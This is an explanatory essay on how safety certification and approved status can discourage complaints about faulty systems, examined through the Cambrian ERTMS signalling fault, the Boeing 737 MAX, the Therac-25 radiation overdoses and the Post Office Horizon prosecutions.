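# How safety certifications can suppress dissent from operators and users

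## What safety approval means and how it can affect complaints

Safety certification is a formal finding by a regulator, or a body acting for it, that a system meets a stated standard. Aircraft, medical devices and many other machines whose failure can kill reach their users only after such a finding, or after the maker has vouched for them under the regulator's rules. Certification is meant to settle in advance whether a system is fit for use, so that the nurse or pilot who works with it doesn't have to decide this each time. It may also affect what happens when they think the system has gone wrong. They may say nothing, others may not believe them, or they may face consequences for speaking up. Certification is only one source of this effect. A system can also have approved status, meaning that people treat it as officially sound, because a buyer has formally accepted it, a city has given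 it a permit or a court presumes that it works.

On the morning of 20 October 2017, a train driver on the Cambrian lines in Wales told the signaller that the maximum speed on the in-cab display took no account of temporary speed restrictions, according to *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, 20 October 2017* (2018), an early report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Since 2011 the line had run on a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which replaces lineside signals and sends permitted speeds to a screen in the cab. Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* states that the signalling computer had restarted the evening before without loading the restrictions, yet a display screen showed them as loaded. Four trains ran without them. RAIB's final report, *Loss of safety critical signalling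 data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), records that one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where it needed to approach at 30 km/h to give people on the crossing enough warning. No accident followed. The driver was right and the official screen was wrong. Modern Railways reported that the signallers, who had seen no sign of a fault, then learned that it affected several trains under their control.

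### What each kind of approval establishes

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design of an aircraft. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a seven-phase process. The agency sets the "certification basis", the rules that the particular design must meet. The manufacturer proposes how to show compliance with each rule and supplies the data and flight tests, and the agency checks them. The type certificate means that the design complies with those rules. A production certificate then covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft.

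A design can comply with its approved specification and still be dangerous. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that safety only makes sense relative to an environment, which is why the FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself. They also report that when software has contributed to accidents in modern aircraft, the fault lay in its requirements or the hazard analysis behind them, never in checking the software against those requirements. Their example is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers did not address the likelihood and danger of a single-sensor fault. A pilot's complaint about frightening behaviour can therefore be correct even if the certificate is also correct, because the aircraft may be doing exactly what its approved specification requires.

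Federal law also lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers. FAA's *Delegated Organizations* describes the usual arrangement, in which a team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees a company that may, for example, approve design changes to its own products. According to the law firm Adams and Reese, the company pays the people in the certifying unit, but they answer to the FAA while they do this work. The FAA still issues the type certificate itself, and a delegated finding has the same content as one the FAA makes. The FAA can also withdraw this authority. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, over production quality. According to FAA (2026), Boeing resumed part of this work in September 2025 and all of it on 20 July 2026.

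The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a strict route and a lighter one for medical devices. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, for which the agency must find enough valid scientific evidence to give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, according to FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances*. A device of low to moderate risk can instead obtain 510(k) clearance if it is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already on the market. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the clearance review as comparative, whereas premarket approval relies on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. The FDA maintains that both routes are based on safety and effectiveness. However, a comparison with a poor predicate gives less assurance, and the agency has acted on this problem by ruling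 out 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012.

The CE mark is a manufacturer's statement that its product meets EU requirements. No central EU body grants the mark, as the European Union's *CE marking* explains, though riskier products need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. Whether a medical device needs this assessment depends on which of four risk classes it falls into, according to a proposal in the files of the Council of the European Union. The manufacturer's statement covers the product as it was when it went on the market, so it may no longer hold if somebody modifies the product afterwards.

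In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal safety standards, but its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles. The law requires manufacturers to take "reasonable care" when they certify.

Each of these approvals establishes only that a given design, for a given use, met a given standard (or matched an earlier product) on a given date. A patient or passenger could easily take any of them to mean that the authorities have found the product safe. Only the airworthiness certificate covers an individual machine, and it describes the aircraft as it left production. The Welsh signallers could not have learned from any of these approvals whether their computer had loaded its data after the previous night's restart.

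### Dissent, and four ways to weaken it

Dissent here means any act that challenges a system's output or its safety. The mildest form is a question or a remark, like the driver's to the signaller. A worker can go further and make a formal complaint, override the system (act against its output or stop it), refuse to use it, or report it to an outside authority. These acts differ in whom the worker has to persuade. A pilot who overrides an autopilot needs nobody's agreement at that moment and answers for it later, while a complaint achieves nothing until somebody else acts on it. A system's approved status may therefore suppress complaints without affecting overrides, or the reverse.

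Safety approval can suppress complaints by weakening workers' belief that the machine is at fault, shifting the burden of proof onto the person who complains, determining what operators learn about the system, and increasing the legal or professional risk of disagreeing.

The effect on belief begins with reputation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, review research in which people treat automated systems as highly capable partly because the systems have a reputation for reliability. In one experiment they cite, by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one before they had seen either at work. The Cambrian investigators describe a related risk in a passage of their report reproduced in the forum thread *RAIB report 17/2019 published* (2019). They warn that railway staff rely so heavily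 on the speeds ERTMS displays that the display may override what staff remember from the weekly printed notices. They also note that the industry intended ERTMS to manage speed restrictions to SIL 4, the most demanding safety integrity level.

Some of this deference is reasonable. In an invented example, a nurse sees a reading that is nine times as likely to come from a faulty monitor as from a sound one. If she had put the chance of a fault at 10% beforehand, she should now put it at 50%. If the monitor's approval had lowered her initial estimate to 1%, she should now put it at only about 8%. This is sound reasoning if the approval covers the function and circumstances she is dealing with. She is mistaken if it does not cover them, or if she treats 8% as zero, since an 8% chance of a lethal dose is ample reason to stop.

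Safety approval can shift the burden of proof to the worker who complains. An employer who receives a complaint about an unapproved machine may have to find out whether it works. If the machine is approved, the employer can presume that it works and ask the worker, who usually has no access to the logs, to show otherwise. English evidence law makes a similar presumption about computers in general. A criminal case in Wales shows how hard the worker's task can be. Prosecutors accused nurses of inventing patients' blood glucose readings because the hospital's database held no matching records from the meters. According to the computing magazine cs4fn, the system silently set aside readings that had an invalid patient number. The hospital then asked the manufacturer to prepare the data for the police, and the manufacturer's engineer "tidied up" by deleting the incomplete records, including the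 readings that the nurses were accused of inventing. The police did not know about the deletion. The defence discovered it during the trial, partly by luck, after noticing strange dips in the logs, one of which fell on the day of the engineer's visit.

*Misunderstanding IT* (2018), a law-review article on the case, describes the manufacturer's products as typical in quality and design. The suspicion was still plausible, since two other nurses at the same hospital went to prison for making up readings. HuffPost's *Bridgend Nurses Jailed After Making Up Blood Sugar Readings For Patients* reports that one bedridden 82-year-old patient went 26 hours without a genuine test. An institution that always believed workers over machines would also sometimes be wrong.

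Approval also shapes what operators know. A US type certificate includes the aircraft's operating limitations, under the regulation reproduced in Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 21.41*, and the manufacturer completes the flight manual as part of the same process. Training also depends on the aircraft type. *Once Again, We Need to Ask*, by Fleischman and Crawford, describes how Boeing kept the 737 designation for the MAX so that pilots qualified on earlier models would not need long and expensive retraining. Those pilots took a short computer course on their own, and Boeing's training bulletins did not mention MCAS. If MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down, these pilots could report that it kept dropping, but could not name the system responsible or ask whether it had failed. Boeing wanted to sell aircraft that cost airlines little in training, and the approval rules made it valuable to present the new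 aeroplane as nearly the same as the old one.

The risks of disagreeing can silence even someone who is sure the machine is wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues give two examples. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable at predicting future behaviour, but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who want to prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse, may be flagged as "overprescribers" and could face sanctions up to the loss of their licence. In both examples, the pressure comes from official adoption and does not depend on a safety certificate. Formal approval can add legal consequences, as in the United States, where premarket approval can bar some of an injured patient's claims against the maker.

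### Automation bias and ordinary silence

Automation bias is one of two better-known phenomena that produce similar behaviour without any approval. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people never look at the evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they look but still defer to the machine. For the strong form, they cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour-cell percentages with AI help. The experts abandoned their own assessment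 for the AI's in 67 cases. This improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all the estimates.

Automation bias overlaps with the effect of approval on belief, since an official finding is one source of a machine's reputation. It has little to do with the other three ways approval can affect complaints. A nurse who cannot get the logs, a pilot who has never heard of MCAS and a doctor afraid of losing a licence may all be judging the machine soundly. People can also trust machines too little. Jovchevski and colleagues note the research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes reject its advice even where it outperforms them. Some dissent is mistaken, and an approval that discourages it does no harm.

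The other phenomenon is silence at work. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, in *Organizational Silence* (2000), argued that whole workforces withhold what they know about problems once they share a belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. They traced that belief to managers who fear bad news and assume that they know best. Amy Edmondson, in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found more learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors, in teams whose members felt safe taking risks in front of one another. Hospital staff who keep quiet about an approved infusion pump may also keep quiet about staffing or a surgeon's temper. If they do, approval has probably added little to their silence, beyond giving managers a respectable reason to dismiss any complaint about the pump.

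### Telling the effect of approval from other causes

There is a serious case that approval helps people who complain. It gives them an official claim to contradict, which an uncertified system lacks, along with a written standard, a record of how the maker claimed to meet it and an authority with power over the maker. European authorities can demand the technical documents behind a CE mark. The FDA can move a whole type of device to the stricter route when new safety information arrives. Even when certification is delegated to the company, US federal regulations in the eCFR require it to ensure that no "interference" affects its certifying staff, which gives an engineer under pressure a rule to quote. The Cambrian driver, too, could appeal to official speed restrictions, which made the complaint more specific than a general sense of going too fast. How much these powers help depends on whether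 reporting schemes get the worker's report to someone who can use them.

Approval can help or hurt a complaint, so each case requires asking whether the complaint would have fared better without it. A hospital or an airline often could not have used an unapproved machine at all, so the comparison has to suppose that the machine entered service on the assurance of its maker and buyer alone. The employer, the commercial pressure and the worker's evidence should stay the same. Approval probably affected the outcome if the people who dismissed the complaint cited it as their reason, if a rule gave it legal force, or if its terms determined what operators knew. It probably did not if the maker would have denied the fault anyway, or if the employer punished dissent on every subject.

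The 737 MAX training at least partly passes this test, because the value of a short course depended on rules tied to the aircraft type. The Welsh nurses' case probably fails it, because police and prosecutors would very likely have trusted a hospital database whatever the regulatory status of the meters that supplied its data.

Even if the answer were clear in every case, these cases would not show how often approval suppresses valid complaints. The Therac-25 and the Post Office's Horizon system are famous because they failed and investigators then looked for ignored warnings. Complaints that supervisors rightly reject don't lead to inquiries, and few people hear of valid ones that led to a quiet repair. According to the FDA, fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year undergo a recall in either of the two more serious classes, which suggests that serious problems are uncommon. But recalls depend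 partly on users reporting trouble, so a device whose users kept quiet would look safe by that count. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson's earlier study of hospital units, faced the same difficulty. The better-led units recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them.

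## Therac-25: hospitals told that an overdose was impossible

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. It fired a beam of electrons at tumours near the skin, or converted the beam into X-rays to reach deeper ones. AECL installed eleven of the machines in North America, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients at four hospitals received massive overdoses. Five of the six complained of burning or shock during the treatment or soon after.

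No official body ever investigated the accidents as a whole. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed them from lawsuits, letters and internal FDA memos. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. AECL later told the journalist Barbara Wade Rose that the article was inaccurate in places, but declined to say where.

### The first two burns

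On 3 June 1985 Katie Yarborough, a 61-year-old manicurist, went to the Kennestone oncology centre in Marietta, Georgia, for radiation after breast cancer surgery. When the machine came on, she felt a red-hot heat. She said the technician had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. Her skin was warm but showed no mark. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, telephoned AECL to ask whether the machine could fire its electron beam without first spreading it out. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not.

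About two weeks after the treatment, Still saw a red patch on Yarborough's back that matched the one on her chest, as if a beam had gone straight through her. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. In the meantime, her cancer doctors, who had never seen an overdose on this scale, kept sending her back for more sessions on the same machine.

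Still spent an evening trying unsuccessfully to make the machine malfunction, then told colleagues and a professional organisation about the case. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) reports Still's recollection that AECL then rang to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. Still is the only source for this, since AECL refused to be interviewed. AECL's own correspondence does show that it gave his question little weight. In August 1986 its quality assurance manager wrote to the FDA that nobody had reported the incident before a lawsuit arrived that March, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". In fact, Yarborough had sued in autumn 1985, and Leveson and Turner conclude that some AECL managers must have known of the accident by that November. FDA investigators found that the company had no procedure for following up suspected accidents.

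The second overdose came seven weeks after the first, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", four times, and each time the same thing happened. The patient described an electric tingling in her hip. A service technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more people that day. An AECL technician later estimated the patient's dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

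AECL did investigate this accident. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they suspected one of the three microswitches that sensed the position of the turntable, which rotates the right equipment into the beam's path. They redesigned the switch system, and in September 1985 AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. In its report to the FDA, AECL was much less confident and admitted that it could only suspect the cause. AECL had warned hospitals to check the turntable, but its letter to American users did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

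### What the assurance rested on

The FDA had cleared the Therac-25 for the American market through the lighter 510(k) process. According to *FDA*, a page on the teaching site ComputingCases.org, the machine counted as equivalent to a device already on sale because AECL had built its software on that of two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. This comparison overlooked the Therac-20's independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

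This also made the older software's good record misleading. In 1986 Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation centre in Chicago, worked out why the fuses on its Therac-20 kept blowing whenever a new class of students arrived. The students edited the settings in unusual ways, and some sequences of edits triggered the same programming error that had caused fatal overdoses in two Therac-25 patients that spring. The Therac-20's hardware blocked the beam, so for years the error had only been a nuisance.

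AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 was a fault tree, which starts from a hazard, works back through the combinations of events that could cause it, and gives each event a probability. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later account of the case, reports that AECL's analysts assumed testing and use had reduced programming errors, and left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They nevertheless gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode" and 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy", without justifying either. At best these numbers described hardware failures inside the computer. The software had also had little testing. *Therac-25 software development and design* records that AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users it had been tested for 2,700 hours, then conceded under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

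Hospital staff probably never saw the fault tree, but they heard a simpler version of its conclusion. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that she understood an overdose to be virtually impossible. Her experience on the job supported that belief. *The Operator Interface* reports that the machine constantly stopped for harmless reasons, about 40 times on some days at one clinic. It displayed the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. Nothing in the manuals suggested that any of these stops could endanger a patient.

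### Yakima and the five orders of magnitude

In December 1985 a patient at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State developed red stripes on her hip after a treatment. The staff realised that this was not a normal skin reaction and looked for causes. Slots in the trays that shape the beam could have made such a pattern, but somebody had already thrown the trays away. The staff ruled out chemotherapy. The patient slept with a heating pad, so they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes.

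The hospital wrote to AECL on 31 January 1986, and a technical support supervisor replied on 24 February that neither a malfunction of the Therac-25 nor an operator error could have caused the damage. The reply gave two pages of technical reasons and added that, as far as AECL could tell, no other patient had suffered "similar damage". AECL had known about the Hamilton injury for seven months. Rose suggests that "similar" may have referred only to the stripes, which is the most charitable reading. The staff recorded the cause as unknown and kept using the machine.

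A year later the hospital's physicist explained the staff's thinking in a report that Leveson and Turner quote. AECL had fitted extra safety devices that September and claimed that they improved safety by five orders of magnitude. Given that figure, the physicist wrote, "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction."

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly such a claim can sway a careful person. Suppose that, before hearing any assurance, the staff would put the odds that a machine fault caused an unexplained injury at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. If they then accept that faults have become 100,000 times rarer, the odds drop to 1 to 900,000. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the machine is at fault as if it is not would raise the odds only to 1 to 900, a probability of about 0.1%. Anyone who believes that figure can reasonably go back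 to suspecting the heating pad.

The mistake lies in treating the safety analysis as certain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If A means "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

P(fault) = P(fault | A) × P(A) + P(fault | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the staff allow a 10% chance that AECL's analysis is invalid, in which case the probability of a fault returns to the original 10%. The case where the analysis is valid adds about one in a million to the overall probability of a fault. The case where it is invalid adds 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. The starting odds of a fault are now about 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 900,000, and the same evidence raises the probability of a fault to about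 91%. It also raises the probability that the analysis is invalid from 10% to about 92%. Even a 1% initial chance that the analysis is invalid leads to a fault probability of about 50%, and a 0.1% chance leads to about 9%.

A doubt of 10% seems reasonable at Yakima. AECL's figure was only a comparison of the new switch system with the old one, but the staff applied it to every way the machine could burn a patient. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL combined the failure rate of a microswitch with those of other interlocks, which would again have left out software. The staff could have asked what the number covered, but they could not have known that AECL was unsure whether the switch had caused the Hamilton accident. Their evidence was also weaker than in the example, because the injury developed slowly and stripes can have other causes. Even if the evidence had been only 100 times likelier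 with a fault than without one, a 10% doubt would have raised the probability of a fault to about 50%, which is far too high to go on treating patients.

Yakima fits a pattern that Leveson (2017) describes in *The Therac-25*. In every accident involving software that she had investigated or read about over 30 years, somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Engineers and managers often kept believing the assessment after the first failure. Leveson remarks that people seem to believe a calculated number more than actual experience.

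### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler prepared to treat Ray Cox, an oilfield worker who had had a tumour removed from his back. Out of habit she typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor up to correct it, and pressed return to keep the other entries. The screen showed the settings as verified. She turned on the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested, so she pressed P to proceed.

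Cox had already felt something like an electric shock, or hot coffee on his back. He knew from eight earlier treatments that this was wrong, and he was getting up to find help when the second shot hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She learned that something had happened when he pounded on the treatment room door.

Her quick correction had triggered a timing error in the software. One part of the software read the chosen mode and moved the turntable to match. Another part used the same entry to set the beam, then spent about eight seconds adjusting the steering magnets. For nearly all of that time, it failed to register changes. If an operator switched from X-ray to electron within those eight seconds, the turntable went to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. X-ray mode needs about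 100 times as strong an electron current as electron mode does, because the filter that evens out the X-rays absorbs much of the output. Without the filter in place, Cox received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across.

The console showed an underdose because the beam was intense enough to saturate the ion chambers that measure the dose, which made them give a low reading. The software had no warning for this condition. An operator who trusted the display would conclude that the patient still needed most of the treatment, and the normal response was to press P.

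AECL sent two engineers, who ran tests for a day and could not produce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, asked whether there had been other overexposures, and by his account AECL's staff said they knew of none. They suggested that Cox had suffered an electric shock. The centre hired an independent engineering firm, which found that the machine did not appear capable of giving one. Hager checked the calibration and found it satisfactory, and the machine went back into service on 7 April.

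Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, Verdon Kidd, and saw the same message. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning. She ran into the room, then went straight to Hager to report that another patient seemed to have been burned. Kidd died three weeks later, and Cox died in August.

Hager took the machine out of service at once. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, entered the prescription over and over until Malfunction 54 appeared. The fault depended on typing speed, and Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. When an AECL engineer called the next day and said he could not reproduce it, Hager told him to type faster. AECL then measured 25,000 rads on its own machine.

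By that point Still, the Yakima staff and Hager had all raised the possibility of an overdose with AECL, and the company had told each of them that it could not happen. AECL changed its position only when a user could produce the fault on demand. That standard of proof was very hard for a hospital to meet, because it had no access to the software and the machine kept no detailed log of what it had done. At Marietta, even the printout of treatment settings had been switched off.

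### The users compare notes

The FDA heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. Manufacturers had to report such injuries at the time, but hospitals did not. *Medical Devices* (1989), testimony by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to hear from reported in any given year. AECL filed its report on 15 April 1986. The same day, it sent customers a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts, without saying why. The FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May. It objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and ordered AECL to notify customers again and produce a corrective action plan.

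The hospitals' physicists had begun to telephone one another, and in August 1986 they formed a user group at their professional association's annual conference. Many first learned about the Marietta accident there. They complained about how little AECL had told them, and its representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours. Vancouver had already added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant, and a Toronto hospital had fitted a monitor to cut off the beam if a single pulse was too strong. In the group's first newsletter, Still listed eight problems with the machine and asked whether it relied too much on software for safety.

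In the Yakima example, such a group could greatly change a hospital's estimate by sharing reports of burns. A hospital that fully accepts the 100,000-fold claim would put the probability of a design fault at only 0.1% after one burn. If it hears of a burn elsewhere on the same model that is equally strong evidence, the odds of a design fault rise from 1:900 to about 10:9, a probability of about 53%. A third burn raises the probability to about 99.9%. These figures assume that the burns had no innocent cause in common. By the time AECL wrote to Yakima in February 1986, three patients at three hospitals had suffered burns, and no hospital knew of more than its own case and perhaps one other.

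The repairs were still incomplete on 17 January 1987, when a second patient at Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. The cause was a different programming error. A counter that could not hold a number above 255 returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at that moment the software skipped its check of the turntable. David Judd, a physicist at the hospital, told Rose that they stopped using the machine. The staff re-examined the woman with the striped burn, found dead tissue under her skin, and concluded that she too had received an overdose.

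On 10 February the FDA asked AECL to tell customers to stop routine treatment, and the Canadian authorities did the same. Both decisions were difficult. Gordon Symonds, a physicist at the Canadian regulator, told Rose that an instruction not to use the machine would have meant telling patients that they couldn't have their treatment.

In March, representatives of every hospital with a Therac-25 met in Toronto with AECL and regulators from both countries. Some physicists brought lawyers. The users reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a ranked list of changes in a single day. Judd recalled that the Canadians wanted the machines running again quickly, while the Americans wanted more modifications. But they resolved that the Therac-25 needed hardware protection whatever AECL did to the software. AECL refused their request to see the source code and told them that the computer had too little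 memory for an audit trail.

The final plan, from July 1987, included a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after one excessive pulse, a device to show the turntable's position independently of the computer, and readable error messages. Dose errors would force a complete restart, so operators could no longer press P to continue. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended the turntable device in September 1985, and that November the Canadian regulator had asked AECL to add it and to stop letting operators continue with the P key after dose errors. AECL had responded by cutting the number of permitted retries from five to three.

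When the work was finished, Judd and an AECL representative tried to cause an accident at Yakima. They disconnected the safety mechanisms one by one and reloaded the old software, but a monitor that measured each pulse still shut the machine down. Tyler's staff refused to use their machine again and returned it for a refund. Leveson and Turner call the repair process user driven. *Medical accelerator safety considerations* (1993), a report by the physicists' professional association, also urged users to take on more responsibility and work closely with manufacturers.

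### Official clearance or the maker's word

No one who dismissed these complaints is on record as citing the FDA's clearance. The technician in Marietta thought a burn was impossible, the Yakima physicist cited AECL's letter, and the engineers at Tyler relied on their own tests. AECL was also slow to do what the Canadian regulator asked in 1985, so it hardly needed official backing to resist a hospital physicist. It would very probably have denied the fault even if the machine had entered service on the company's assurance alone.

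Clearance did have some indirect effect. Alan Rawlinson, a physicist in Toronto, wrote afterwards that people in the field knew that many codes and regulations guided manufacturers and had perhaps become complacent, though he gave at least as much weight to the machines' excellent record. The FDA had also audited the changes that AECL made after Hamilton, which may have made the 100,000-fold claim easier to believe. More seriously, hospitals had no independent judgement of the software to set against the maker's, because the clearance rested on a comparison with an earlier device. Once the FDA looked closely, it became the users' strongest ally, even though, according to ComputingCases.org, it could recommend a recall but not force one.

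AECL's denial of earlier incidents did far more damage than the clearance, and the two accidents at Tyler are the best evidence for this. The machine's official status and AECL's assurance that it could not overdose anyone were the same on 11 April 1986 as on 21 March. Hager accepted that assurance after the first burn and put the machine back into use, but he shut it down the same day after the second. If AECL had answered truthfully when he asked about earlier incidents in March, he would have known then that Cox was not the first patient to be overdosed.

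## Post Office Horizon: sub-postmasters against a computer presumed reliable

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office, the state-owned company behind Britain's post office counters, began installing in its branches in 1999. It records what each branch sells and pays out, and calculates how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The FDA had cleared the Therac-25, but no regulator certified or cleared Horizon. Its approved status came from the Post Office and the English courts. The Post Office accepted the system under its contract with the supplier, then insisted for almost twenty years that it was robust. The courts presume that a computer works properly. The case therefore tests whether approved status can defeat valid complaints without a safety certificate.

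In August 1999 the Post Office refused to accept Horizon under its contract with the supplier, ICL (part of Fujitsu), partly because branch accounts did not always match the data that reached its central systems. It accepted the system a month later, while ICL was still working on the problem.

Most of the people who had to rely on Horizon were sub-postmasters, who are self-employed and run a branch under contract, often at the back of a shop. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, describes how the Post Office wrongly accused hundreds of postmasters, managers and assistants of theft and fraud because of faults in the system.

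### From a wrong balance to a criminal charge

At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock in the branch and entered the totals. Horizon compared them with its own figures and displayed any difference. A shortfall meant that the branch had less than Horizon's figure.

From 2005 the screen gave sub-postmasters no option to dispute a shortfall. They could pay it in cash or by cheque or, if it was more than £150, "settle centrally", which moved the sum to a central account so that the Post Office could collect it later. Sub-postmasters had been able to hold an unexplained difference in a suspense account, but the Post Office removed this function for most purposes that year. A branch also had to complete its accounts before it could move to the next trading period. Someone who thought the figure was wrong could accept the debt, stop trading, or commit the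 crime of false accounting by declaring that the missing cash was there.

Horizon's lack of an option to record a dispute was a design choice. As a result, shortfalls that sub-postmasters contested looked the same in the accounts as those they admitted, and the Post Office could produce a signed balance as proof that the sub-postmaster had agreed with it.

Sub-postmasters could object only by calling a helpline. Its staff could suggest recounting the cash or looking for a mistyped entry, but they could not examine the software. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in the Hampshire village of South Warnborough, followed the helpline's instructions and saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double on the screen. Many sub-postmasters later told the inquiry that the helpline or their managers had said nobody else was having such trouble, much as AECL had told the hospital in Yakima. Fujitsu's support engineers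 kept a log of known errors that sub-postmasters could not see.

The Post Office then demanded payment. The older standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for any losses caused by their assistants. Under this wording, the Post Office had to show that there was a real loss and that the sub-postmaster or an assistant had caused it, but in practice it treated Horizon's figure as proof of both. Many people paid from savings or borrowed from relatives because the Post Office could end their contracts, which often meant losing their livelihoods.

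The final step was prosecution. Any person or company in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office had its own investigators and lawyers. The organisation that claimed to have lost the money therefore also investigated the suspect and decided on the charge. It prosecuted more than 700 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases involving Horizon data. It charged Hamilton with stealing about £36,000, but dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money and not to blame Horizon.

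### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, in June 2005. By her account, the books did not balance from the first day. She later caught employees stealing and dismissed them, which seemed to explain the problem, but the shortfalls continued. She rang the helpline, put in money borrowed from family, and eventually began to overstate the cash in the branch. In January 2008 auditors found a shortfall of about £74,000. She admitted false accounting but denied theft.

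Her case was not clearly one of machine error, because she had signed false accounts and there had been real thefts at the branch. A fair investigation would have needed Horizon's records to separate losses caused by theft from any caused by errors in the system.

Misra's trial in October 2010 was one of the few in which the defence had its own computer expert, Charles McLachlan. He received transaction data for part of the period but not Fujitsu's full error records, so he could suggest how the software might have failed but could not show that it had failed in her branch. He knew of one bug, which had caused false figures at a branch in Callendar Square, Falkirk. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for the prosecution, said there was no sign of it in Misra's data. Her lawyers asked the court more than once to halt the case because the Post Office had disclosed too little,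 but the judges refused.

In his summing-up, the trial judge told the jury there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money. He then asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of branches for several years, and fundamentally robust. The jury convicted her, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

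Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a different bug, which had unbalanced the accounts of about 60 branches. Their notes record a concern that publicity could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and give them "ammunition" to blame it for future discrepancies. The bug was in a new version of the system that arrived after Misra's suspension, so it could not explain her losses. But it bore directly on the prosecution's claim that Horizon was robust, and the defence did not learn of it. After the verdict, a senior Post Office lawyer, Jarnail Singh, wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

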